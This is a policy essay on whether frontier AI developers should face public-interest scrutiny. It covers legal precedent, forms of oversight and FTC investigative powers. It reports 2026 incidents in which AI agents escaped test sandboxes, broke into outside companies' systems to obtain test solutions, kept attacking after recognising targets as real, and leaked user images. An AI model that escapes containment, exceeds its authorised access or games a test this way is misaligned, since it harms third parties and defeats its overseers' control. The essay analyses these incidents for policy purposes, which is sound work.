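# Whether AI developers should be investigated as public-interest institutions, and what regulators can demand of them

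## What would it mean to treat an AI developer as a public-interest institution?

A public-interest institution is a private body whose conduct affects the public so much that the state claims a standing right to examine it. Banks, for example, belong to their shareholders, but government examiners read their loan files in good years and bad because a bank's failure can hurt its depositors and cause other banks to fail. Drug makers and telephone companies are subject to similar oversight. Governments in the United States and Europe are now deciding whether the few companies that build the most capable AI systems should be too.

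Treating an AI developer as a public-interest institution is a policy and confers no legal status. It differs from a public-benefit charter, which OpenAI and Anthropic both have. Such a charter requires directors to weigh the public good against profit but gives officials no right to inspect the company. The policy would add a standing right for officials to examine a developer without first suspecting it of wrongdoing.

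### The companies, and what outsiders cannot see

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, each of which can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to TensorFeed's summary, the Act's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act has a separate category for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, the EU Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers both laws.

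In the United States, "AI developer" usually means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. They compete with Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, but American and European officials have much less power over the Chinese companies. Developers rarely publish how much computing they used in a training run, so outsiders mostly have to estimate which ones exceed a computing threshold.

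That is a small example of a general problem. The public gets the finished product and a "system card", the developer's summary of its own tests of the model. The developer keeps most of the rest private, including unreleased models, the work it gives them internally, its full test records, and its security failures. Even a government laboratory may need the developer's consent to see a model early. According to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026), the *Financial Times* revealed in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the UK's AI Security Institute.

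System cards contain real information. The system card for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reported that the model tried to get out of its sealed test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments designed so that it could not solve the task any other way. But without the underlying records, an outsider can't tell what the model did in each case or whether the company counted the attempts sensibly.

### The incidents of 2026

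In the summer and autumn of 2026 some of this hidden material came out, in pieces and by several routes.

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a swarm of AI agents had broken in and reached some of its internal datasets and several of its credentials. AI agents are programs in which a model carries out long series of actions with little or no human direction. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models that the public downloads. It reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know whose agents they were.

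Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. During an internal test of hacking ability, they had escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet, then broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so regulators who looked only at products on sale would not have examined it.

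OpenAI published a much fuller account on 26 August, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes. The agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also got into the systems of a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. On 27 June, weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity, but they concluded that the test did not need to stop. A month before that alert, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing all this, but nobody outside the company could have known about the alert at the time.

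The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. In the worst case, the models reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. By the time of publication, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the unauthorised access.

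Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. That may be right, since the models had false information about where they were. But in all four runs of the worst case, the model at some point identified the target as real in its written reasoning, and this never stopped the attack. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it had not released most of the transcripts it used.

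Anthropic later described a fourth incident, from January 2026, recorded in a set of transcripts that the automated scan in its first search had passed over. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Muncaster reports that the model took administrator access to an outsider's system and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and reported no further cases. Preparing for an outside review therefore uncovered an incident that the company's own review had missed.

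Other cases surfaced because people outside the companies looked for them. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In early September, a group called the Nightingale Collective reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki, which the agents had taken over as a message board. OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own. Later that month, researchers at Transluce, an independent AI research group, found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico, according to Nolan's *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (2026). Agents at Meta and Moonshot AI also broke out of containment, according to Axios' *AI agents have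 a history of escaping tests* (2026).

OpenAI's own disclosures kept coming:

- On 17 September it described six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework, as Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reported.
- On 25 September it admitted that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The users had not opted out of having their data used for training, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*.
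- The same day it reported that an agent had got onto the internet again on 20 September, after the company had tightened its controls in August. It paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, recounted.
- By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of agent activity that might concern them, a figure given in TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*.
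- In mid-October it added four incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", and it had taken months to discover or disclose them, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported.

The largest figure for the total number of incidents comes from Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, whose unnamed sources spoke of OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers investigating "tens of thousands". The figure includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the cases had caused no known harm, so it is close to useless as a measure of danger. It does give a sense of how much material companies hold in their files, and of how little a public list of a few dozen incidents can settle. Published totals are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because a company that searches harder will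 find more incidents.

OpenAI conceded in September that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour. Each company was choosing what to look for, what to count and when to publish.

### An old legal idea

American courts have argued before about when a private business becomes the public's concern, or "affected with a public interest". That phrase came from a seventeenth-century English treatise on ports by the judge Matthew Hale and entered US constitutional law with *Munn v. Illinois* in 1877.

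*Munn* concerned grain storage. Farm produce from the Midwest passed through fourteen big warehouses in Chicago, controlled by nine firms that agreed their prices each year. Illinois set a maximum price and required a licence. Munn and his partner, who ran one of the warehouses, ignored both rules, and the state fined them $100. They argued that the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to take property without due process of law, protected their right to set their own prices. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must "submit to be controlled by the public for the common good".

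Illinois's regulation of the grain warehouses in *Munn* included a right of inspection from the beginning, though people mostly remember the case as one about prices. The state's 1870 constitution required the warehouse owners to post weekly sworn statements of the grain they held and to let anyone with grain stored there inspect the relevant books.

Justice Stephen Field objected in dissent that the majority's reasoning had no limit, since the public has an interest in almost every business. His objection had merit, and the Court spent decades looking for a limit. By the 1920s, it held that a state generally could not control a business's prices unless the business belonged to a special class "affected with a public interest". On that basis, the justices struck down limits on the resale price of theatre tickets, the fees of employment agencies and the price of petrol. Nobody ever convincingly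 explained why a grain warehouse belonged in this class and a petrol station did not.

In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the Supreme Court held that a state could regulate any trade for adequate reason, provided that the rule was not arbitrary or discriminatory. New York had set a minimum milk price of nine cents a quart to help its dairy farmers during the Depression. Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents, effectively giving away the bread. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Owen Roberts accepted that the milk trade was neither a monopoly nor a public utility, but held that the state could still regulate it because there was "no closed class or category" of businesses open to regulation.

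So the label no longer set a constitutional limit on which businesses government could regulate, because any business could now qualify. Regulation continued under ordinary statutes. Congress even kept the wording in the Federal Power Act of 1935, which still declares the business of transmitting and selling electricity to be "affected with a public interest." State commissions kept setting electricity rates and examiners kept visiting banks, without first having to prove that the industry belonged to a special class.

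A legislature can examine AI developers without showing that they are monopolies or that they resemble grain warehouses. But calling a company a public-interest institution does not give officials any power over it. An official who wants OpenAI's test records needs a statute that authorizes the demand, and the constitutional protections for speech and against unreasonable searches still apply.

### Five forms of scrutiny

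People who call for AI developers to face scrutiny can mean at least five different things by it.

- An investigation is a time-limited inquiry into particular conduct, backed by power to compel documents or testimony. The Federal Trade Commission opened one into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.
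- A market study gathers information about how an industry works, without accusing anyone. In January 2024 the same agency ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to report on the investment deals between AI developers and cloud companies.
- Supervision is continuing oversight of named firms by officials who have wide access and discretion over how to act on what they learn. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps teams of examiners assigned to the largest national banks all year round.
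- In an independent audit, an outside expert checks a company's claims and reports on them. The nearest example in AI is the six days that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent on OpenAI's premises studying the Hugging Face breach, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described.
- Licensing makes a company get permission before it acts. A drug maker cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

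The METR and Redwood visit was only the nearest equivalent to a statutory audit, because it depended on OpenAI's agreement. The researchers did publish their own analysis, which is more than most outsiders have managed. But the law requires a listed company to have its accounts audited, even in a bad year.

The distinction between the power to ask and the power to stop applies to all five. The Alabama attorney general's office used the power to ask in August 2026, when it sent OpenAI a subpoena, a compulsory demand for evidence, about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had to deal with the demand, but the subpoena did not oblige it to halt a test or withdraw a model. Two months earlier, the US government had used the power to stop, although no federal licensing law for AI models existed at the time. It forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable model from public release, citing cybersecurity concerns,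 as Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reported. The model came back about two weeks later with a new safeguard, which Anthropic acknowledged would make it refuse some harmless requests.

Regulators use investigations and market studies mainly to demand information, although an investigation can end in a lawsuit and a court order. Under licensing, a company may not proceed until the regulator approves. Bank supervisors can both demand information and stop a bank from proceeding, which is a large part of why banks take their questions seriously. An auditor normally can do neither, unless a law or a contract attaches consequences to the audit report.

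Mistakes with the two powers also cause different harms. An unnecessary demand for documents takes up lawyers' time and may expose trade secrets. An unnecessary order to withdraw a model takes it away from all its users, including people using it to defend their networks.

The alert of 27 June shows why a regulator might want both access to a developer's records and the power to halt a test. An official with a right only to OpenAI's monitoring records could have learned of the alert that week, but would have had to persuade the company to halt the test. An official who could only order a halt would have had no reason to do so, because nobody outside OpenAI knew of the alert.

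## Do frontier AI developers warrant closer scrutiny than other companies?

Many companies can harm strangers, and all of them keep secrets. Officials and courts usually start asking questions only after someone has been hurt and complains. Anyone who wants the state to inspect frontier developers before anyone complains of harm has to explain how they differ from, say, a company that makes accounting software.

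*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an institute in Oxford, and their co-authors, argued that the most capable models differ from ordinary software because dangerous abilities can appear in them unpredictably, safeguards on a released model can fail, and theft or publication can spread a model quickly. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which is relevant to critics' complaint that the industry is writing its own rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), another early paper by researchers at the centre and their co-authors, treated some regulation as inevitable and asked what form it should take.

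Both papers relied largely on forecasts. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. A year later, Schuett and colleagues still listed AI agents that evade human control among the "more speculative" dangers. In 2026, agents from several companies got out of their test environments and into other people's computers. Developers have now lost control of agents during testing, though these escapes fall well short of what Schuett and colleagues feared, which was agents that copy themselves and gather resources. California's law now uses the computing threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested as an example.

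### How much proof each power needs

The premises behind a demand for records are fairly modest: the developer probably holds information that matters to outsiders, they can't get it another way, and handing it over won't do much damage.

An order to stop a test or withhold a model normally needs all of that and more. The official must be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, often enough that the harm prevented outweighs the good models delayed. Somebody also has to stop the official from using the power to punish enemies. A set of claims can't be more probable than a smaller set contained within it, so the argument for control needs more proof than the argument for information. (A flat cap on computing power is an exception of sorts. It requires little knowledge of any one company, but very strong evidence that large models are dangerous.)

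Anderljung and colleagues graded their proposals in this way. They wanted governments to consider increasing their "visibility" into AI development straight away, through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection. They reserved licensing for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

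Supervision falls between the two. Justifying it requires showing that problems recur and that an occasional inquiry would catch them too late.

Collecting information also carries risks. A file on how a model breaks into computers would be useful to attackers, and Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to gather only what they clearly need and show it to few people. Even so, the evidence from 2026 is good enough to justify investigations. It supports some continuing supervision reasonably well, but licensing only weakly.

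### The case for scrutiny

Schuett and colleagues start from negative externalities, which are costs that a business imposes on people outside it, such as pollution from a factory. They add that a frontier developer might cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. The company will therefore take risks that it would refuse if it had to bear the full cost.

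The first half of this argument has come true, since neither Hugging Face nor the Modal Labs customer whose systems the agents entered had any part in OpenAI's test. But the known damage in 2026 came to things like stolen credentials, copied code and exposed personal data, and none of it looked likely to bankrupt anyone, so the second half has not come true. The argument therefore supports investigating incidents now, but it supports standing supervision only for someone who also predicts that future models will cause much larger harms.

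The gap in knowledge between developers and governments is a better reason for closer scrutiny. Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulators who lack information will aim at the wrong targets or choose remedies that don't work. Every company knows more about itself than the government does, but a car regulator can buy a car and crash-test it. Nobody outside OpenAI could have bought the model behind the Hugging Face breach or seen the June alert.

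In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Howell (2024) accepted that this gap exists. Howell added that people inside the companies are still finding out what their own systems can do, so officials could read every document and still not know. Anthropic's first search of its own records supports this point, because it missed an incident. But the company looked again when it had to gather material for an outside evaluator. Of the arguments for scrutiny, this one has the best evidence, and it justifies both investigations and routine reporting.

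Schuett and colleagues also argued that market incentives will push developers to spend too little on safety. A company that expects the winner of a race to take the whole market may neglect safety to get there first. This would justify special treatment only if competition made developers skip precautions they would otherwise take and customers could not punish them for it.

The evidence on incentives is mixed. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alert, but nobody has shown that they did so because of competition rather than poor judgment. OpenAI later paused training twice, which is expensive. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that even leaders of frontier developers were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. They might do this because they are stuck in a race that none of them can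 leave on their own, or because they want to slow down their rivals. Internal emails and safety budgets could help settle which it is, but getting them would take an investigation. Until someone has examined that evidence, the incentive argument alone can't justify a permanent regime.

Another argument for closer scrutiny is that many companies can depend on one developer's model. As Anderljung and colleagues described, a developer offers the same model to all its customers, and other companies build it into their own products, possibly including safety-critical ones. A fault in the model then reaches all of those products at once. If customers could not easily switch models and would all fail together, the case for scrutiny would resemble the one for monitoring banks or power grids.

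The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how many people one AI supplier can affect overnight. According to *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a newsletter essay written days afterwards, the order barred foreign nationals from using the models Fable and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by cutting off all its customers, including the millions who had been using its product. But those customers could turn to OpenAI or Google, whereas a household whose electricity fails cannot simply switch suppliers. Regulators should not supervise AI developers on the grounds that people depend on them until a market study has established which hospitals, banks and government offices rely on which models, and how long they would need to change.

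The companies' talk of a public mission is the weakest ground for scrutiny, because their models would be just as dangerous without it. OpenAI and Anthropic have public-benefit charters, and several developers say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Schuett and colleagues reasoned that democratic governments ought to have a say in anything so transformative. That may be right, but the reason is the technology's potential effects rather than the developers' stated aims.

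The mission does make it harder for a company to object to questions. Days before the June order, Anthropic had called on governments "to block or deter the deployment of models" that carry a significant risk of catastrophe. A company that wants officials to have that power can hardly object when they ask for its test results. When a developer makes specific promises about safety, officials also have a good reason to check whether it kept them, though neither step requires a resident inspector.

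### The case against

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has long argued that the United States already has the laws it needs. Courts can hold companies liable for negligence and defective products, and consumer-protection agencies can punish deception. He thinks a new regulator would restrict useful products because of hypothetical harms, whereas these institutions respond to harms that have happened.

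Officials did use existing law in 2026, in the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and Alabama's subpoena. But a victim can sue only if they know about the injury and who caused it. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, and Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. Ordinary liability works badly when only the wrongdoer has the evidence. Thierer's argument is a decent one against a new licensing agency but a poor one against investigations, because consumer law depends on them.

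Howell objected on different grounds, arguing that inspectors would have no solid standard to inspect against. The argument draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. Howell counted 767 uses of the word "risk" in the EU's AI Act and 101 in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order never mentioned uncertainty, and the EU text mentioned only legal uncertainty. Howell complained that such rules produce named compliance officers and audited paperwork, while the real surprises are things nobody thought to include in that paperwork.

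Schuett and colleagues largely agree about the state of the science, accepting that safety practices are immature and that testing for dangerous abilities is far from rigorous. Their solution depends on the difference between rules and principles. A rule might require a developer to test a model according to a particular protocol, while a principle might require only that frontier systems be "safe and secure". Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt to new facts but leave companies less certain and create more work for regulators.

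Because nobody yet knows the right rules, Schuett and colleagues would begin mostly with principles and tighten them into rules as knowledge improves. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. Officials would need powers to investigate and correct bad practice, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. This approach depends on the claim that judging a company's safety practices is much easier than prescribing them. That sounds plausible, but Schuett and colleagues also assumed that regulators had, or would soon have, some of the expertise to judge them. Their recommendation to build that expertise urgently suggests that they were not taking it for granted.

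Howell's objection is strong against licensing, since no agreed test shows whether a new model is safe enough to release. It is much weaker against an inquiry into what went wrong this summer. Investigators don't need a mature science of AI safety to ask why agents that were supposed to be offline were on the internet, or who read the alert and what they did next. They can hold a company to its own account of its precautions. Supervision is a harder case because supervisors without settled standards have to rely on judgement, and a company may be unable to tell whether that judgement is sound or driven by hostility.

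David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, thinks the push for regulation serves the companies that already dominate. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups. Regulation can favor large companies because a compliance department takes up a smaller share of their revenue.

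Many Americans are also suspicious of AI companies' motives. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, asked about the motives behind regulations that AI companies propose. Only 9.1% chose the answer that these proposals "are primarily designed to protect the public". A self-interested company can still propose a good rule, though.

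Sacks could be right about the effects only if the costs fell on small companies. California's heaviest duties apply only above a revenue threshold that nearly all start-ups fall below. A company growing towards that threshold has a fairer complaint, and requiring a licence to train large models would make its position worse. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, and suggested subsidies for smaller developers. An investigation of OpenAI has roughly the opposite effect, since OpenAI has to pay for lawyers that its smaller competitors don't need.

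The British government's 2023 white paper on AI held that scrutiny should follow harmful uses. It said that AI's risks "depend principally on the context of its application", in a passage quoted by Anderljung and colleagues. A model that writes persuasive copy can serve an advertiser or a propagandist, and the law might sensibly pursue the propagandist rather than the developer. This approach is often right when customers misuse a model. It also matches public concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

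But the Hugging Face breach involved no customer. OpenAI was testing its own unreleased model. Anderljung and colleagues predicted in 2023 that developers would use some models internally without ever releasing them widely, and that rules aimed at particular industries would miss some of the gravest dangers. The British view could still cover the breach if OpenAI's test counted as a harmful use. But a regulator who follows harmful uses would then be regulating the developer anyway, and the approach would differ little from entity-based regulation, which attaches duties to the company itself.

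The last objection is that state control of computation is itself a danger, and *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* argues this forcefully. The title refers to a proposal by Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, to license AI models as the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines. The essay opposes this but considers the June order worse, comparing it to the FDA telling everyone to stop drinking milk and refusing to explain why. In its view, the government has begun to treat a general-purpose technology as a weapon. If officials can pull a model for unpublished reasons, companies will hold back new ones because they can't tell what would trigger the next order.

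This is a serious argument, and the June order is an example of what it warns about. Anderljung and colleagues had listed abuse of government power, including by narrow political interests, among the risks of their scheme. They had also recommended that governments first learn what developers are doing and develop standards, and only then consider licences. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead went straight to a licence requirement for one company, without a published standard.

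Yet the objection applies much more to control than to information, and the essay itself calls for Congress to pass a statute with clear standards and transparent procedures, run by civilian officials. Supervision under such a statute would be much less frightening than a letter from the Commerce Secretary.

### What the public wants

Public opinion bears on whether people will accept companies checking themselves, though it can't show that scrutiny works. The best-documented recent survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), questioned 1,320 US adults between 16 June and 19 July, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Asked about the government's efforts to regulate AI so far, 68% of respondents said "too little", 22% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". Majorities of both parties chose "too little" (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans).

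The interviews ended two days before OpenAI admitted that the agents inside Hugging Face were its own, so these answers were not a reaction to that news. In February and March, 65% of 1,330 adults had answered "too little", and the change since then is small enough to be due to chance.

Later polls found similar views. In late September, Quinnipiac reported that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. This result is more informative because the question mentioned the possible slowdown. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that about eight in ten adults considered keeping AI under human control an "extremely" or "very" important task for the government. Ortutay and Sanders reported that only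 about half of adults in that poll attached the same importance to promoting innovation.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered in a survey of 1,007 people on 10 and 11 June. This finding needs more caution because the institute is an advocacy group and a forced choice pushes people without a firm view to pick a side.

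Support for "standards" or "regulation" also doesn't show what powers people want officials to have. Somebody can want AI companies to meet independent standards without wanting government staff in their offices or a licence for each new model. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll that was more specific about who should regulate AI, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). People are less sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third weren't sure.

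## What can US federal investigators make an AI developer hand over?

No US federal agency has a standing right to inspect AI developers. When federal officials wanted information from them in 2026, the task went to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and competition agency. The FTC can demand almost any relevant record from almost anyone. It has much less power to act on what it finds, because to win a consumer case it must show that a company misled consumers or injured them unfairly.

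### What the FTC Act forbids

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC (2025) gives separate tests for "unfair" and "deceptive" in an overview of its authority.

Deception means a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It must also be material, which roughly means that it would affect what the consumer buys or does. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone.

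A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false statement. The FTC must prove that the practice seriously injures consumers or is likely to, that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Neither this test nor the one for deception requires a company to show that its product is safe before selling it.

### How the agency compels answers

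The FTC's main tool in consumer cases is the civil investigative demand (CID), a compulsory order for documents, written answers, physical items or testimony, which it issues before any lawsuit. Journalists usually call it a subpoena. Section 20 of the FTC Act lets the agency send one to any person or organisation, whether or not they are a suspect, that it has reason to believe may hold relevant information.

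The statute and the agency's procedural rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), set out the steps:

1. The Commission passes a resolution authorising compulsory demands, and a commissioner signs each one. Staff cannot sign on a commissioner's behalf. The demand must describe the suspected violation and name the law involved.
2. The recipient meets FTC staff, normally within 14 days, to argue about what it has to produce. It must bring people who understand its records.
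3. A recipient that still objects can petition the Commission to limit or quash the demand. It has 20 days, or less if the demand is due sooner, unless staff grant an extension. The same Commission that authorised the demand then rules on the petition within 40 days. Meanwhile, the recipient must comply with any parts it has not challenged.
4. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. A company that disobeys the court's order is in contempt.

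Petitions and rulings go on the public record, except for confidential details, so a company that contests a demand cannot do so privately.

Someone with knowledge of the search must sign a sworn certificate that the company has handed over everything the demand covers. It is hard for an AI developer to be sure of this. Anthropic's first search of its own test records missed an incident, and the company later searched 481 million transcripts. An honest mistake is not perjury, but an executive who has to sign the certificate has good reason to ask how the search was done.

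Witnesses testify under oath and in private, with a lawyer beside them. They can invoke the right against self-incrimination, although the government can then grant immunity and compel them to answer.

The rules also let the FTC require electronic media for "inspection, copying, testing, or sampling". This might cover a copy of a model, which would be far more useful to an investigator than a description of one. But a developer would surely object to handing over its most valuable secret, and the rule was presumably written with hard drives in mind. In consumer cases, the FTC can't use an "access order", which lets officials in its other investigations go through a company's files themselves. The developer searches its own files instead, so investigators have to know roughly what to ask for.

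The FTC can also issue a 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, which requires a company to file a special report on its business and practices. It can use these orders to study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. A company that ignores an order gets a notice of default, and if it still hasn't complied after 30 days, it owes a penalty for every further day of delay.

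The FTC's rules bar it from using 6(b) orders to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so a CID is the better choice for building a case. A 6(b) study is better for informing the public, because the FTC can publish its findings where this serves the public interest, while material from a CID normally stays confidential unless a case follows.

### How little the courts require

The U.S. Supreme Court was once suspicious of such demands. In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), the FTC wanted all the letters and telegrams that tobacco companies had exchanged with their wholesale customers during 1921, and the Court refused to enforce the demand. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes complained of "fishing expeditions into private papers", in a passage quoted in the law-review article *Administrative Power of Investigation* (1947). The FTC could demand only documents relevant to its inquiry, and it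 first needed some evidence that they were relevant.

By the 1940s, the Court allowed investigators much more latitude. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to give records to the official enforcing the federal minimum-wage law, arguing that he had not yet shown that the law applied to them. The Court replied, in effect, that he was investigating to find out whether it did. According to law.co's summary, a court need only check that the law authorises the subpoena, that the material is relevant and that the request is not unreasonably broad.

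In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the FTC. The agency had ordered salt producers to stop certain trade practices and later demanded reports to check that they were complying. The Court upheld the demand because it was within the agency's authority, it was not too indefinite and the information was reasonably relevant. The FTC did not have to accuse anyone first. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the demand would have been valid even if it came from "nothing more than official curiosity".

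The salt companies also pointed out that the FTC had never used its power this way. The Court held that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused. So OpenAI would not succeed by arguing that the FTC has never investigated how a company tests its models.

*American Tobacco* is now relevant mainly as a warning against overly broad demands. A court would easily enforce a demand for everything Anthropic holds on its four known incidents, but a judge would probably tell the FTC to narrow a demand for all 481 million transcripts, since nearly all of them are unrelated to any incident.

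*Oklahoma Press* matters more to AI developers. A company that receives a CID about an unreleased model may want to object that consumer law doesn't cover its internal tests. Unless that is obviously true, a court will usually make the company answer the questions first and argue about the law later.

### The investigation of 2026

The FTC normally keeps its investigations secret, but on 30 September a spokesperson confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, after the *New York Post* broke the story.

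Officials have given inconsistent accounts of when the FTC's investigation began. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the spokesperson said the agency opened it in the summer. A senior official told the *Post* that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had opened it "a few weeks ago", but also before the Hugging Face breach, which became public in July. A Reuters report, BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), says only that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the breach made them more urgent. If the investigation did start before the breach, something other than escaped agents may have prompted it.

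On 14 October, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to a source quoted in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The demands covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the demands but would not discuss them further.

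The FTC probably requested marketing materials because it hopes to build a consumer protection case around the hacked servers. Investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff were telling each other. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the companies received the demands on the day the FTC sent them, the standard deadline for a petition to quash was 3 November at the latest, unless FTC staff extended it.

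The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the spokesperson would not give details (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC also plans to question METR, the nonprofit evaluator whose researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the breach. METR's legal position is quite different from the developers', though some coverage treated them alike, including *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The FTC Act defines a "corporation" as one that carries on business for its own or its members' profit, so it is hard to see how the agency could charge a genuine nonprofit with an unfair practice. But the FTC can send a CID to any legal entity, so it can still make METR a witness. In mid-October, Curi's source expected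 demands to outside AI organisations to come later.

METR would be a useful witness because its researchers have seen records that the FTC has not, and they could tell investigators which documents to request. That would partly make up for the agency's inability to browse the files.

### What earlier inquiries produced

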